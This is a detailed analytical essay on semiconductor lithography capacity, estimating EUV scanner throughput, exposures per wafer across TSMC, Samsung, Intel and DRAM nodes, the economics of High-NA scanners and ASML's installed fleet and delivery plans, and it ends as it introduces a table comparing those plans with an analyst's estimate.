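Smaller improvements to ordinary machines matter more for output before 2031, and the 3800E has already had two. ASML delivered the first 3800E in March 2024 at 195 wafers per hour and promised 220 after an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. Since April 2026, a further upgrade to 230 has been available for every 3800E.

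Older machines can be made faster too. Maas and colleagues' 2023 roadmap showed productivity packages at 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. None of these is faster than a new 3600D, so they were evidently meant for the 3400 series. ASML had also run a 3600D at 185 wafers per hour with a more reflective collector, though in its own facility rather than a customer's. In July 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that the company's upgrades covered every version of its Low-NA scanners, and that customers were asking for more upgrades, which it planned to introduce in 2027 and 2028 (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Upgrades suit chipmakers that have run out of cleanroom space, because they add capacity without taking up more of it. However, a machine loses production time while ASML's engineers work on it.

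It is less clear whether the 1,000-watt source will be among the upgrades. Michael Purvis of ASML told Reuters, according to TechSpot, that the advance is compatible with the existing hardware architecture, so it may be. But ASML's roadmap ties the higher speeds to new models, and a machine built for 220 wafers per hour would also need faster stages to make full use of the light.

Meanwhile, new scanners are getting faster. The NXE:3800F, rated at 260 wafers per hour, is due to ship from 2027 and in full volume from 2028, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026). About a fifth of the scanners shipped in 2026 are still 3600Ds, and hardly any will be in 2027. That is why ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that shipping 30 percent more scanners in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. This implies a gain of 11 or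 12 percent per scanner, which would match a rise in the average rating of new machines from about 212 to 236 wafers per hour. The average would reach 236 if 3800Fs replaced the fifth of shipments that are 3600Ds and all the 3800Es ran at 230.

In 2022, scanners made 28 to 33 percent of the exposures they would have made by running at their rated speed all year. If the average rating in early 2026 was about 165 wafers per hour, the same percentages give 410,000 to 480,000 exposures per scanner a year, so Patel's 591,000 is probably too high for the machines in place when he spoke. He expects another 430 scanners to be added by the end of 2030. If those have an average rating of 250 and upgrades bring the older ones to 175, the fleet would average about 220 and each scanner would make 540,000 to 650,000 exposures a year, a range that includes Patel's figure.

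Patel's number falls in the middle of that range. He said he was ignoring future gains in throughput, but his 75 wafers per hour already seems to include most of the gains before 2031. Adding a large speed-up based on ASML's ratings would count much of the same improvement twice. His figure could be too low if a shortage pushes utilisation well above its 2022 level, or too high if 2 nm chips need much larger doses.

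## How many EUV exposures a wafer needs

At Patel's rate of 591,000 exposures a year, one scanner can support about 42,000 N5 wafers but only 24,000 wafers of TSMC's first 3 nm process, because each 3 nm wafer needs more EUV exposures. Chipmakers almost never publish the number of exposures per wafer, so most available figures are trade-press reports or analysts' estimates.

### Counts for logic

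TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, used EUV on up to four layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. N6 reportedly adds one more. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* gives up to 14 layers for N5. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives up to 25 for TSMC's original 3 nm process, now called N3B, and credits the figure to SemiAnalysis and the investment bank China Renaissance. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) also gives 25 for N3B, and 19 for its replacement, N3E.

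TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) reports counts for Samsung from the Korean outlet TheElec. Intel (2026) describes savings on particular layers of its 18A process but gives no total. The best guide to future counts is an ASML investor presentation, *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024), which projects that the average for advanced logic will rise from 19–21 exposures in 2025 to 25–30 in 2030, counting each High-NA exposure as two standard ones.

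| Node | EUV exposures per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | Press report (Tom's Hardware) |
| TSMC N6 | up to 5 | Press reports of one layer more than N7+ |
| TSMC N5 | up to 14 | Press report (AnandTech) |
| TSMC N3B | 25 | Estimate (Patel and Ahmad) |
| TSMC N3E | 19 | Estimate (Patel and Ahmad) |
| TSMC N2 | 20–26 | Assumption, explained below |
| TSMC A16 | no public figure | |
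| TSMC A14 | no public figure; perhaps 25–30 | ASML's average for 2030 (Harchandani) |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | Press report (TrendForce) |
| Samsung 2 nm | 26–29 | Press report (TrendForce) |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | over 30 | Press report of a plan (TrendForce) |
| Intel 18A | no public total | |

Most of these sources give their counts in "layers", but at least for N3 they seem to be counts of exposures. Patel and Ahmad's count falls when TSMC prints a layer with one exposure instead of two, which wouldn't change the number of layers.

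The agreement among the N3 figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them come from SemiAnalysis, including the 20 in Patel's gigawatt calculation. ASML's figure of 19–21 is a more independent check, but it can't be an average over all advanced wafers. Epoch AI's wafer estimates for 2025 imply an average of about 16 exposures across TSMC's N3 and N5 wafers, or 18 if all the N3 wafers were N3B. ASML's figure probably describes the newest nodes, in which case it fits N3E well.

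### Why the count rose to 25 and fell to 19

Wiring density is usually given as a pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. A standard EUV scanner's theoretical limit of 10 nm applies to a single line, so the tightest possible pitch is about 20 nm. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the practical limit for one exposure at about 32 nm with the resists and alignment of the time.

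To go below that pitch, a factory can use double patterning, which splits the layer's pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches one half, then coats the wafer again and prints and etches the other. This can reach a pitch of 21 to 23 nm, but not 16 nm, because the two halves never line up perfectly. The layer now takes two EUV exposures and nearly twice as many of the other process steps.

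From N7+ to N5, the count rose mainly because EUV replaced DUV on layers that would otherwise have needed several DUV exposures. N5's tightest metal layer has a pitch of 28 nm, already below the practical limit, which fits Patel and colleagues' statement that N5 has one double-patterned EUV step. At N3B, TSMC shrank more of the wiring past the limit. Patel and Ahmad list six double-patterned layers: the contacts to the transistors, the three lowest metal layers, and two layers of vias, the vertical connections between metal layers. By their figures, N3B had 19 EUV layers, six of them printed twice. If N5's 14 exposures include its one repeat, N5 had 13 EUV layers, and roughly half of the increase in exposures from N5 to N3B came from new EUV layers and half from double patterning.

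N3B was expensive and had poor yields. For N3E, TSMC widened the pitches slightly and went back to printing those layers once, which cut the number of EUV exposures from 25 to 19. In exchange, the standard memory cell grew from 0.0199 to 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as at N5, and logic became a little less dense. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* also describes TSMC giving up density to reduce cost.

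The sources disagree about how many layers changed. TSMC's conference paper, which Patel and Ahmad quote, mentions three layers, not six. Changing three layers would reduce the count only to 22, unless TSMC also dropped EUV from other layers. AnandTech's *TSMC*, an article on the later N3P process, says that N3E avoids EUV double patterning completely. That is hard to reconcile with the 23 nm pitch that Patel and colleagues give for N3E's lowest metal layer. A poster on SemiWiki, an industry forum, also thinks that some double patterning remains. The figure of 19 could therefore be a few exposures too low.

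For AI chips, N3E and its variants matter much more than N3B. Nvidia's Rubin uses N3P, according to Chiam and colleagues, and N3P refines N3E while keeping its design rules. If Rubin's N3 wafers needed 25 exposures instead of Patel's 20, each gigawatt would take 275,000 more exposures.

### New transistors and wiring on the back

At N2, TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets instead of wrapping over an upright fin. Although this is a big change to the transistor, it probably has little effect on the number of EUV exposures. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) points out that most EUV lithography goes into contacts, vias and metal layers, so the pitch of the wiring matters more.

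The SemiWiki poster guesses that N2 keeps N3's metal layers, which would leave the count near 20. But Samsung's 2 nm process reportedly needs at least 26, and Patel and colleagues thought in 2023 that nodes of this class could contain more than ten double-patterned EUV steps. The table's range of 20 to 26 reflects this disagreement. The lower half seems more likely to be right for TSMC, which had just learned from N3B what double patterning costs.

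Chipmakers are moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. Until recently, a chip's signal and power wires all sat on the front, above the transistors. With the power wires moved, Intel's 18A has more room for signal wires on the front. The lowest metal layers can then have a pitch of 32 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026), an article by Intel. That pitch is just wide enough for a single EUV exposure. Intel reports up to 44 percent fewer masks on two of the lowest signal layers, which would save only four masks if the two layers otherwise needed nine in total.

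The back of the wafer needs lithography too, and how much depends on the design. Intel's power connections are more than 150 nm apart, so DUV scanners can print them easily. TSMC's A16 and Samsung's planned SF2Z instead connect power directly to the underside of each transistor. Patel and Koch estimate that these contacts are about 50 nm apart and have to line up to within 5 nm, on a wafer that bonding has already distorted. A single DUV exposure can't print them, so chipmakers must use several DUV exposures or EUV. A16 could therefore need more or fewer EUV exposures than N2, depending on whether the back adds more than the front saves.

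TSMC has delayed A16 to 2027 and plans A14 for 2028. It does not plan to use High-NA scanners on any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), so standard scanners will have to make all of A14's EUV exposures until then.

### Stretching patterns instead of printing them twice

In 2023 the equipment maker Applied Materials announced Sculpta, a machine meant to replace some of the second exposures. The factory prints a layer once, with its holes or slots a little too short. Sculpta then fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle, which, according to Applied, lengthens the openings 20 times as much as it widens them.

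Applied estimated that removing one EUV double-patterning step would save $250 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafer starts per month, and $50 in manufacturing costs per wafer. The equipment estimate is plausible. At that volume, one extra exposure per wafer adds 1.2 million exposures a year, enough to occupy two scanners at Patel's rate. A scanner cost about $170 million then, so avoiding the extra exposure would save about $340 million, minus the price of Sculpta itself.

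How many exposures this could remove depends on why the factory prints a layer twice. Sculpta can bring the ends of two lines closer together or enlarge a via, but it can't fit more lines into the same space, so the factory still needs any second exposure that adds lines. If an N2 wafer needs 26 exposures and Sculpta removes three, the same scanners could process 13 percent more wafers. Removing ten would allow 62 percent more, but Patel and colleagues say pattern shaping won't work everywhere.

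They also reported that a first customer, which had worked on the tool with Applied since about 2017, would use it for the metal wiring of a node entering volume production in late 2024 or 2025. There has been little public evidence of adoption since then. If Sculpta has replaced many exposures, ASML's outlook doesn't show it. ASML said in presenting its results for the last quarter of 2025 that EUV layer counts had risen at its key customers, and it stood by its November 2024 forecasts. ASML benefits commercially from high layer counts, but it also sees its customers' orders.

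### Counts for memory

DRAM makers call their recent processes 1a, 1b and 1c (1α, 1β and 1γ at Micron). These are the fourth, fifth and sixth generations of what the industry labels 10 nm-class memory.

SK hynix used EUV for one layer at 1a and has added more layers with each generation since. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* reports five or more for 1c in its text and six in its headline. Micron used repeated DUV exposures instead of EUV for 1β, according to eeNews Europe's *Micron ships 1β DRAMs made without EUV*. It adopted EUV at 1γ but did not disclose the number of layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron unveils DDR5-9200 memory*.

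| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix 1a | 1 | Press report (TweakTown) |
| SK hynix 1b | 4 | Press report (TweakTown) |
| SK hynix 1c | 5–6 | Press reports (TrendForce, TweakTown) |
| Samsung 1c | 6–7 | Press reports (TrendForce, Chen) |
| Micron 1β | 0 | Press report (eeNews Europe) |
| Micron 1γ | 1 | Press report (Lee) |

Using more EUV has not clearly produced better results. Samsung, the heaviest user, scaled back its EUV plans in order to improve yields, and Lee quotes a Samsung official describing internal regret over the "unreasonable introduction of EUV in DRAM". SK hynix adopted EUV later and had better yields and profits. Micron's approach also has limits. An industry source in a TrendForce article says that replacing one EUV layer with repeated DUV exposures is manageable, but that the difficulty grows quickly beyond three layers.

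HBM doesn't necessarily use the newest DRAM process. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* describes SK hynix's 1c process as the foundation for HBM4E and HBM5. This suggests that SK hynix makes HBM4, the version in Rubin, on an older process. Micron planned to make HBM on 1β. The five exposures per DRAM wafer that Patel's total implies may therefore be too high for Rubin. If half the memory came from SK hynix's 1b, a quarter from Samsung's 1c and a quarter from Micron's 1β, the average would be 3.6 exposures per wafer. A gigawatt would then take 1.8 million exposures instead of 2 million.

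By 2030 the error is probably in the opposite direction. Harchandani expects the DRAM average to rise from 5 exposures in 2025 to 7–10. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024) sets out ASML's model for 2030, which assumes that memory makers will have partly moved to a cell a third smaller than today's. Applying ASML's 2030 averages for logic and memory to Patel's wafer counts gives 2.7 to 3.5 million exposures per gigawatt. His 700 scanners could then supply 117 to 152 gigawatts a year, compared with 207 in the earlier estimate. But this calculation applies 2030 exposure counts to 2026 chips. Chips made on newer processes do more computing per wafer, so the ceiling on computing power would fall by less than the ceiling on gigawatts, if it fell at all.

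The memory figures also show that chipmakers can partly choose how many EUV exposures to use. Micron sold DRAM made without any, so memory makers could free some EUV scanners for logic if the shortage became bad enough. They would need more DUV scanners and cleanroom space, and would probably get lower yields.

### The same scanners on N5, N3E and N2

Suppose a chipmaker has 100 scanners, each making 591,000 exposures a year, and uses all of them for one node at a time.

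| Node | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per year | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 14 | 4.2 million | 352,000 |
| N3E | 19 | 3.1 million | 259,000 |
| N2, low assumption | 20 | 3.0 million | 246,000 |
| N2, high assumption | 26 | 2.3 million | 189,000 |

With the same EUV machines, a chipmaker can produce about a quarter fewer wafers on N3E than on N5. Moving from N3E to N2 reduces output by another 5 percent under the low assumption about N2's exposures per wafer, and by 27 percent under the high one.

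With N3B's 25 exposures, the 100 scanners could have supported only 197,000 wafer starts a month. Switching to N3E raised that by 32 percent, the same increase as buying 32 more scanners. At Patel's price of $300 million to $400 million each, the extra scanners would have cost $10 billion to $13 billion.

### Why the count alone can mislead

The 32 percent figure is based on equal exposure times. Some exposures probably take longer, because printing a dense pattern in one exposure often takes more light. The SemiWiki poster describes N3E's change as a move from double patterning to single exposures at a high dose of light.

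On the scanner timings worked out earlier, an NXE:3800E takes 16.4 seconds per wafer at 30 mJ/cm², of which 6.3 seconds are fixed regardless of dose. Printing a layer twice at that dose takes 32.8 seconds. Printing it once at 60 mJ/cm² takes 26.5 seconds, so halving the number of exposures saves only a fifth of the time. At about 79 mJ/cm², the single exposure would take as long as the two at 30 mJ/cm².

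If N3B made all 25 exposures at 30 mJ/cm², it needed 410 seconds of scanner time per wafer. If N3E uses 30 mJ/cm² for 13 exposures and 60 mJ/cm² for the six that replaced double exposures, it needs 372 seconds. The number of exposures falls by 24 percent but scanner time falls by only 9 percent, so the same scanners can process 10 percent more wafers, rather than the 32 percent more they could process if every exposure took the same time. These doses are illustrative, since TSMC doesn't publish its own. TSMC would still save the masks, etching and other steps that go with a second exposure, so switching to single exposures could be worthwhile even if it freed little scanner time.

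A wafer with fewer exposures can take more scanner time if the exposures need a higher dose. Nineteen exposures, all at 50 mJ/cm², take about 440 seconds, longer than 25 exposures at 30 mJ/cm². An analyst who takes the number of exposures from one node and the scanner speed from another can therefore badly misestimate how many wafers can be made. A ceiling on production depends on the total scanner time per wafer more than on either number alone. Patel's 20 exposures at 75 wafers per hour amount to 16 minutes for each N3 wafer.

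## What High-NA scanners add and what they cost

A High-NA scanner can print in one exposure some patterns that a standard EUV scanner has to split across two or three. This saves scanner time only if the single exposure takes less time than the ones it replaces. The effect on world output also depends on how many standard scanners ASML could have built instead. Ten High-NA systems were running at four customers in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026), compared with several hundred standard ones.

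### Finer lines, half the field

Under the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest printable feature is inversely proportional to the numerical aperture. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 therefore makes features 1.67 times smaller, which ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* page rounds to 1.7. Features shrink in both dimensions, so about 2.9 times as many transistors fit in the same area. The practical pitch limit for one exposure on standard scanners was about 32 nm in 2023. If it shrinks by the same factor, it falls to about 19 nm, and a 23 nm metal layer like N3E's would need only one exposure.

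A higher aperture also widens the cone of light, so the light strikes the mirrors at a wider range of angles. EUV mirrors reflect well only over a narrow range, so the scanner would otherwise lose much of its light. Bits&Chips explains that ASML avoided this by increasing the magnification, which brings the angles back into that range. The new optics shrink the mask's pattern eight times in one direction and four times in the other, while standard optics shrink it four times in both. Because the mask is the same size, the field on the wafer is half as long, 26 by 16.5 mm instead of 26 by 33 mm.

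A larger mask would have kept the full field, but chipmakers preferred the smaller field because the industry had built its mask-making and inspection equipment around six-inch square masks (Patel, Koch and Graphein, *ASML Dilemma*, 2023). Suppliers also already struggled to make blank EUV masks of that size without defects.

Using half fields raises the number of fields on a standard wafer from 96 to up to 192. The true number may be slightly lower, because smaller fields follow the wafer's round edge more closely, but it can't be below 165, the wafer's area divided by the area of a half field. ASML gave the High-NA machines faster wafer and mask stages to limit the time lost to the extra starts and stops.

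High-NA scanners halve the largest die that fits in one field, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. This is a problem for AI processors in particular. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* puts the biggest Nvidia and Google dies at about 800 square millimetres. A High-NA scanner has to print a die that size in two halves that meet at a seam, which is called stitching. Stitching slows the scanner, and any misalignment at the seam can ruin the chip.

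Intel lets its customers either use stitching, for which it provides design tools, or fit their designs within the half field. A designer could replace one 800 mm² die with two 400 mm² dies, each no more than 16.5 mm wide, and connect them in the package. The layout must still suit both field sizes because the factory prints most layers on other scanners, which use the full field. DRAM makers are less constrained by the half field because their chips are much smaller than it.

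### Throughput

ASML rates its High-NA scanners at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and its standard ones at 30 mJ/cm². Malik's *The Future Of EUV* takes the speeds of both High-NA models from ASML's 2026 conference papers. 3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* also gives the first model's speed at a lower dose.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Basis |
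|---|---|---|---|
| EXE:5000 | 185 | 20 | Press report (3DTested) |
| EXE:5000 | 110 | 50 | ASML papers (Malik) |
| EXE:5200B | 175 | 50 | ASML papers (Malik) |
| EXE:5200B | 135 | probably 50 | Acceptance tests (TrendForce) |

The power of the light source may explain why one figure for the EXE:5200B is 135 wafers per hour and the other is 175. The EXE:5000's two speeds imply that each wafer takes about 10.6 seconds of fixed time plus 0.44 seconds for every mJ/cm². The fixed time is four seconds longer than the estimate for a standard NXE:3800E, which makes sense because the EXE:5000 exposes twice as many fields. If the EXE:5200B has the same fixed time, it needs about 1.6 times as much light to reach 175 wafers per hour as to reach 135. ASML's 1,000-watt source is more powerful than its current 600-watt one by close to that ratio, and Malik says the 175 figure relies on the 1,000-watt source.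 ASML can't sell that source yet, so 135 is the safer figure for the next few years.

Another possible explanation is that the EXE:5200B is already faster than 135 wafers per hour on small chips. TrendForce gives the 135 for an "AB mode", which probably means alternating between the two masks that a stitched chip needs. "AA mode" probably means using the same mask throughout. ASML expects successors to reach 160, 175 and finally 180 wafers per hour in AB mode by the end of the decade. In AA mode, it expects more than 210.

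### The break-even test

Suppose that one High-NA exposure replaces k exposures on a standard scanner. The High-NA machine then does the work of this many standard scanners:

value = k × (High-NA throughput ÷ standard throughput)

The table compares the EXE:5200B with an NXE:3800E, which exposes 220 wafers per hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and, by the earlier estimate, 156 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm².

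| Exposures replaced (k) | 135 against 220 | 175 against 220 | 135 against 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.39 | 2.60 |

For k = 1, the last column gives the fairest comparison, because both machines print the same pattern and need similar doses. In that column, a High-NA scanner is worth slightly less than a standard one. For k = 2 or 3, the first column is a better guide, at least until the stronger source arrives, because each standard exposure prints a coarser part of the pattern and can use less light.

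The lower availability of High-NA systems reduces these values a little. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reports that they were available 84 percent of the time in July, with a target of 90 percent for the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term. SemiWiki gave about 93 percent for the standard NXE:3600D in 2022. If High-NA systems are available 84 percent of the time and standard ones 93 percent, the value for k = 2 falls from 1.23 to 1.11.

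The dose matters more. Patel, Koch and Graphein argue that the dose a pattern needs rises exponentially as its features shrink, so a High-NA scanner slows down sharply when printing very fine lines, while a standard scanner that splits the same lines into two coarser patterns runs near full speed. On the timings above, two standard exposures at 30 mJ/cm² take about 33 seconds per wafer. An EXE:5200B that processes 135 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm² would take the same time for one exposure at about 69 mJ/cm². If the High-NA exposure needs a higher dose than that, double patterning on a standard scanner uses less scanner time.

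ASML responds that High-NA images have 40 percent more contrast, which it says allows chipmakers to reduce the dose. Both effects are real, and the outcome depends on the layer. SemiAnalysis also describes a possible workaround, directed self-assembly, in which a polymer coating arranges itself along a roughly printed pattern and repairs it. That would allow a much lower dose.

### The standard scanners ASML doesn't build

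A High-NA machine is a net gain only if its value in the table exceeds the number of standard scanners ASML gives up to build it. ASML doesn't publish that number. In July 2026, Fouquet told analysts that the company would get its planned increases by making better use of existing cleanrooms, across all its products, and that it was not sacrificing High-NA supply to do so (StatementDog's transcript). High-NA machines take up some of that space, but ASML could have used it to build more standard scanners only if suppliers could have delivered the parts, and the two types use different optics.

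The price ratio gives a rough estimate of how many standard scanners ASML forgoes to build one High-NA machine. Tom's Hardware puts the EXE:5000 at $380 million to $400 million, about double the price of a standard scanner. If each High-NA machine displaces two standard ones, it reduces total capacity at k = 2, and slightly at k = 3 unless it can run at 175 wafers per hour. If it displaces only one, it increases capacity at k = 2. The price ratio may well overstate the displacement, since prices also reflect what customers will pay. Patel's newer price of $300 million to $400 million for an EUV scanner would put the ratio much closer to one, if High-NA prices haven't risen too.

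A High-NA scanner costs twice as much as a standard EUV scanner and has 0.8 times the throughput, so each exposure costs 2.5 times as much. *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that SemiAnalysis reached the same ratio from data IBM presented. At that ratio, High-NA saves money only where one exposure replaces at least three masks. A four-mask sequence costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA exposure.

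ASML's finance chief said that an earlier analysis by Patel's firm undervalued the simpler process, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML fires back at accusations that its next-gen High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*. A simpler process also gets wafers out of the factory sooner. Fouquet says the cost advantage will come once the machines are as mature as standard ones. But Patel and colleagues note that in 2020 ASML advertised High-NA as cheaper than double patterning, and from 2021 only as less complex.

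During a shortage like the one ASML expects in 2027 and 2028, cost per exposure matters less than usual. A chipmaker that can't get another standard scanner may be willing to pay 2.5 times as much.

### Evidence from factories

Intel has by far the most experience with High-NA scanners. In July 2026 it became the first company to ship a logic chip in volume with layers printed by High-NA. These chips are a subset of its Panther Lake laptop processors, made on the 18A process. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes the layers as "dual-qualified", meaning Intel can print them on either type of scanner, and reports that yields match between the two. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on its High-NA machines, including tests and research, and said that throughput and availability met its expectations.

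Intel also says that its existing tools now give customers more output, which is plausible but isn't evidence that High-NA passes the break-even test. ASML doesn't name the layers involved, but a standard scanner can print the pitch of 18A's lowest metal layers in one exposure, so k may be just 1. The extra output would then come from Intel using machines it already owned, and ASML has already given up the standard scanners it could have built instead of those. Malik reports a more favourable result, also from Intel, in which one High-NA exposure replaced three standard ones and cut the number of mask-related steps by a similar factor. A reduction like that would make a High-NA scanner worth building even if ASML had to build one fewer standard scanner as a result.

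High-NA scanners are still lightly used. Together they had made 500,000 exposures by December 2025 and 1.35 million by mid-July 2026. The additional 850,000 exposures in about seven months work out to about 146,000 a year for each of ten systems, a quarter of the figure Patel assumes for a standard scanner. Many of the systems do development work, so the low rate is weak evidence of how fast they could run.

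SK hynix installed an EXE:5200B in its M16 DRAM factory in 2025, but so far uses it to develop future products. Samsung and TSMC have each had an EXE:5000 for research, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has published results comparable to Intel's.

Another machine is at a laboratory ASML runs with the Belgian research institute imec. Since early 2024, ASML and imec have been adjusting the scanner, resist and masks to work together. Geert Vandenberghe, who heads imec's patterning research, called it "a remarkable feat" that real chips were already in sight (van Gerven (2026), in *High-NA tool*). According to the same article, volume production was expected to take another year or two.

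### Adoption plans and the larger mask

TSMC resisted High-NA longest. In the spring of 2026 it still preferred to get the most out of its existing EUV machines, according to Techzine (2026), and it publicly called High-NA too expensive. Raaijmakers (2026), in *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV*, suspected that TSMC and ASML were negotiating through the media. In September the two companies jointly announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 (ASML, 2026).

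| Company | Product | Planned volume use |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Selected 18A layers | Began in 2026 |
| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| SK hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic | From 2030 |
| Samsung | 1 nm logic | About 2030 |

Samsung's DRAM date comes from its joint statement with ASML (2026), and SK hynix's comes from a company statement carried by Euronext. Samsung's logic date comes from a Korean press report that TrendForce cites. Intel also plans to use High-NA for the most critical layers of 14A, the node after 18A.

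TSMC and ASML also announced a plan to restore the full field with a larger mask. The new format is 12 inches long and still six inches wide, so it holds twice the pattern. A scanner could then print an 800 mm² die without a seam and would need only half as many fields per wafer. TNW reports that Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Reuters this would raise productivity by 40 percent. A machine that processes 135 wafers per hour would then process about 190.

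The plan calls for a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready scanners by 2033, so it will not affect the ceiling for 2030. Samsung has joined, Intel has worked on the format for more than three years, and SK hynix was still considering whether to join. The suppliers of mask blanks, pellicles, mask writers and inspection tools all have to change their equipment, an expense the industry avoided by choosing the half field.

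### Will High-NA raise output before 2030?

The optimistic case starts with existing High-NA scanners, which add capacity wherever a factory puts them into production. DRAM could benefit next, since Samsung and SK hynix plan to start using High-NA in 2028 and DRAM chips are small enough to need no stitching. Memory accounts for about 40 percent of the exposures in Patel's estimate for one gigawatt, and every DRAM exposure that moves to High-NA frees time on a standard scanner. Replacing several exposures with one also saves scarce cleanroom space, because the wafer needs fewer process steps.

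However, TSMC makes most of the world's AI logic and won't use High-NA in volume until 2030. The few new High-NA machines at other companies will first spend much of their time on development. In 2022 ASML planned capacity for 20 High-NA systems a year by 2027 or 2028, but SemiAnalysis doubted in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* that ASML would ever need that much. ASML sold one system in the second quarter of 2026. Larger shipments should begin only in 2028, according to the summary of an earlier call in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

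If ASML shipped five High-NA systems in 2027, ten in 2028 and 20 in 2029, and all 35 went straight into production at 135 wafers per hour, they would do the work of 43 standard scanners at k = 2, or 64 at k = 3. If ASML gave up no standard scanners to build them, they would add 7 to 11 percent to the capacity of the roughly 600 scanners that Patel's figures imply for the end of 2029. If it gave up one standard scanner for each High-NA system, the gain would be 1 to 5 percent. If it gave up two, total capacity would fall by 1 to 4 percent.

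Even the best of these results requires every High-NA machine to start immediately on layers that would otherwise need two or three exposures, which is unlikely given the adoption dates. Ignoring High-NA therefore probably shifts the 2030 ceiling by only a few percent, less than the uncertainty about how many exposures a standard scanner makes.

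## How many scanners are working, and how many wafers they can start

The world's supply of EUV exposures depends mostly on the number of standard scanners, which grows as ASML delivers new ones and shrinks as chipmakers retire old ones. If r is the share of scanners that chipmakers retire in a year, then:

scanners next year = scanners this year × (1 − r) + deliveries

Patel's estimate of 700 scanners at the end of 2030 follows from this equation with 250 to 300 scanners at the start, 430 deliveries and r = 0. ASML has since raised its delivery plans. The starting number and r get less attention than deliveries, although a modest change in r changes the result more than the new plans do.

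### Shipped, installed and in production

ASML reports how many scanners it sells, but not how many its customers are running. Maas and colleagues count 181 shipped by the end of 2022, and Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* gives 48 for 2025. If ASML shipped 40 to 50 a year in 2023 and 2024, it had shipped a total of 309 to 329 by the end of 2025.

That is higher than Patel's range, but the two can be reconciled. A scanner that left ASML in the autumn of 2025 was probably still being assembled or tested at the end of the year. If installation takes six months, this applies to half of the year's 48 shipments, or 24 machines. Perhaps ten of the shipped machines were High-NA systems, apparently including some of the 48. In the call transcript *ASML Holding NV*, Fouquet describes the roughly 65 systems due in 2026 as an increase of more than 50 percent, which implies no more than about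 43 comparable ones in 2025. Subtracting the uninstalled and High-NA machines leaves 275 to 295 standard scanners installed.

Chipmakers also reserve some scanners for developing future processes. There is no public figure for their share, so the last step in the table uses an assumed 10%.

| Count at the start of 2026 | Scanners |
|---|---|
| Shipped, including High-NA | 309–329 |
| Installed, standard EUV only | 275–295 |
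| In production, if a tenth do research | about 250–265 |
| Patel's estimate | 250–300 |

Patel's range covers both lower counts, and he doesn't say which one he means. If he means installed machines, his calculation leaves out the scanners that had left ASML's factory but not yet processed a wafer at the start of 2026, because they are in neither his starting number nor the 2026 deliveries. Including them would add about 24 scanners to each later year's total, or roughly 3 percent in 2030.

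### What ASML plans to deliver

ASML raised its production plans during 2026. In April, it planned for at least 60 standard scanners that year and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. That would make about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the numbers ASML and the analysts used on the July call.

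Demand rose even faster. In July, Fouquet told analysts that "the capacity is there to meet the demand", although he added that customers were still revising their forecasts. By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand even if both 30 percent increases went ahead, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*.

The 30 percent refers to machines, which Dassen called "boxes" on the July call, according to StatementDog. His 45 percent refers to added wafer capacity, so applying it to the number of scanners would give 94 for 2027, nine too many. The 45 percent already includes an allowance for faster new models, so adding a separate one would count their extra speed twice.

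The plans are less certain for later years. By July, ASML had almost all the orders it needed for 2027 and a significant number for 2028, but Dassen said it did not have orders for 110. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that customers interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030 have not completed those purchases and can change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines.

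The table compares the plans with Patel's March estimate. It holds deliveries at 110 after 2028, which leaves aside whether ASML could expand further.

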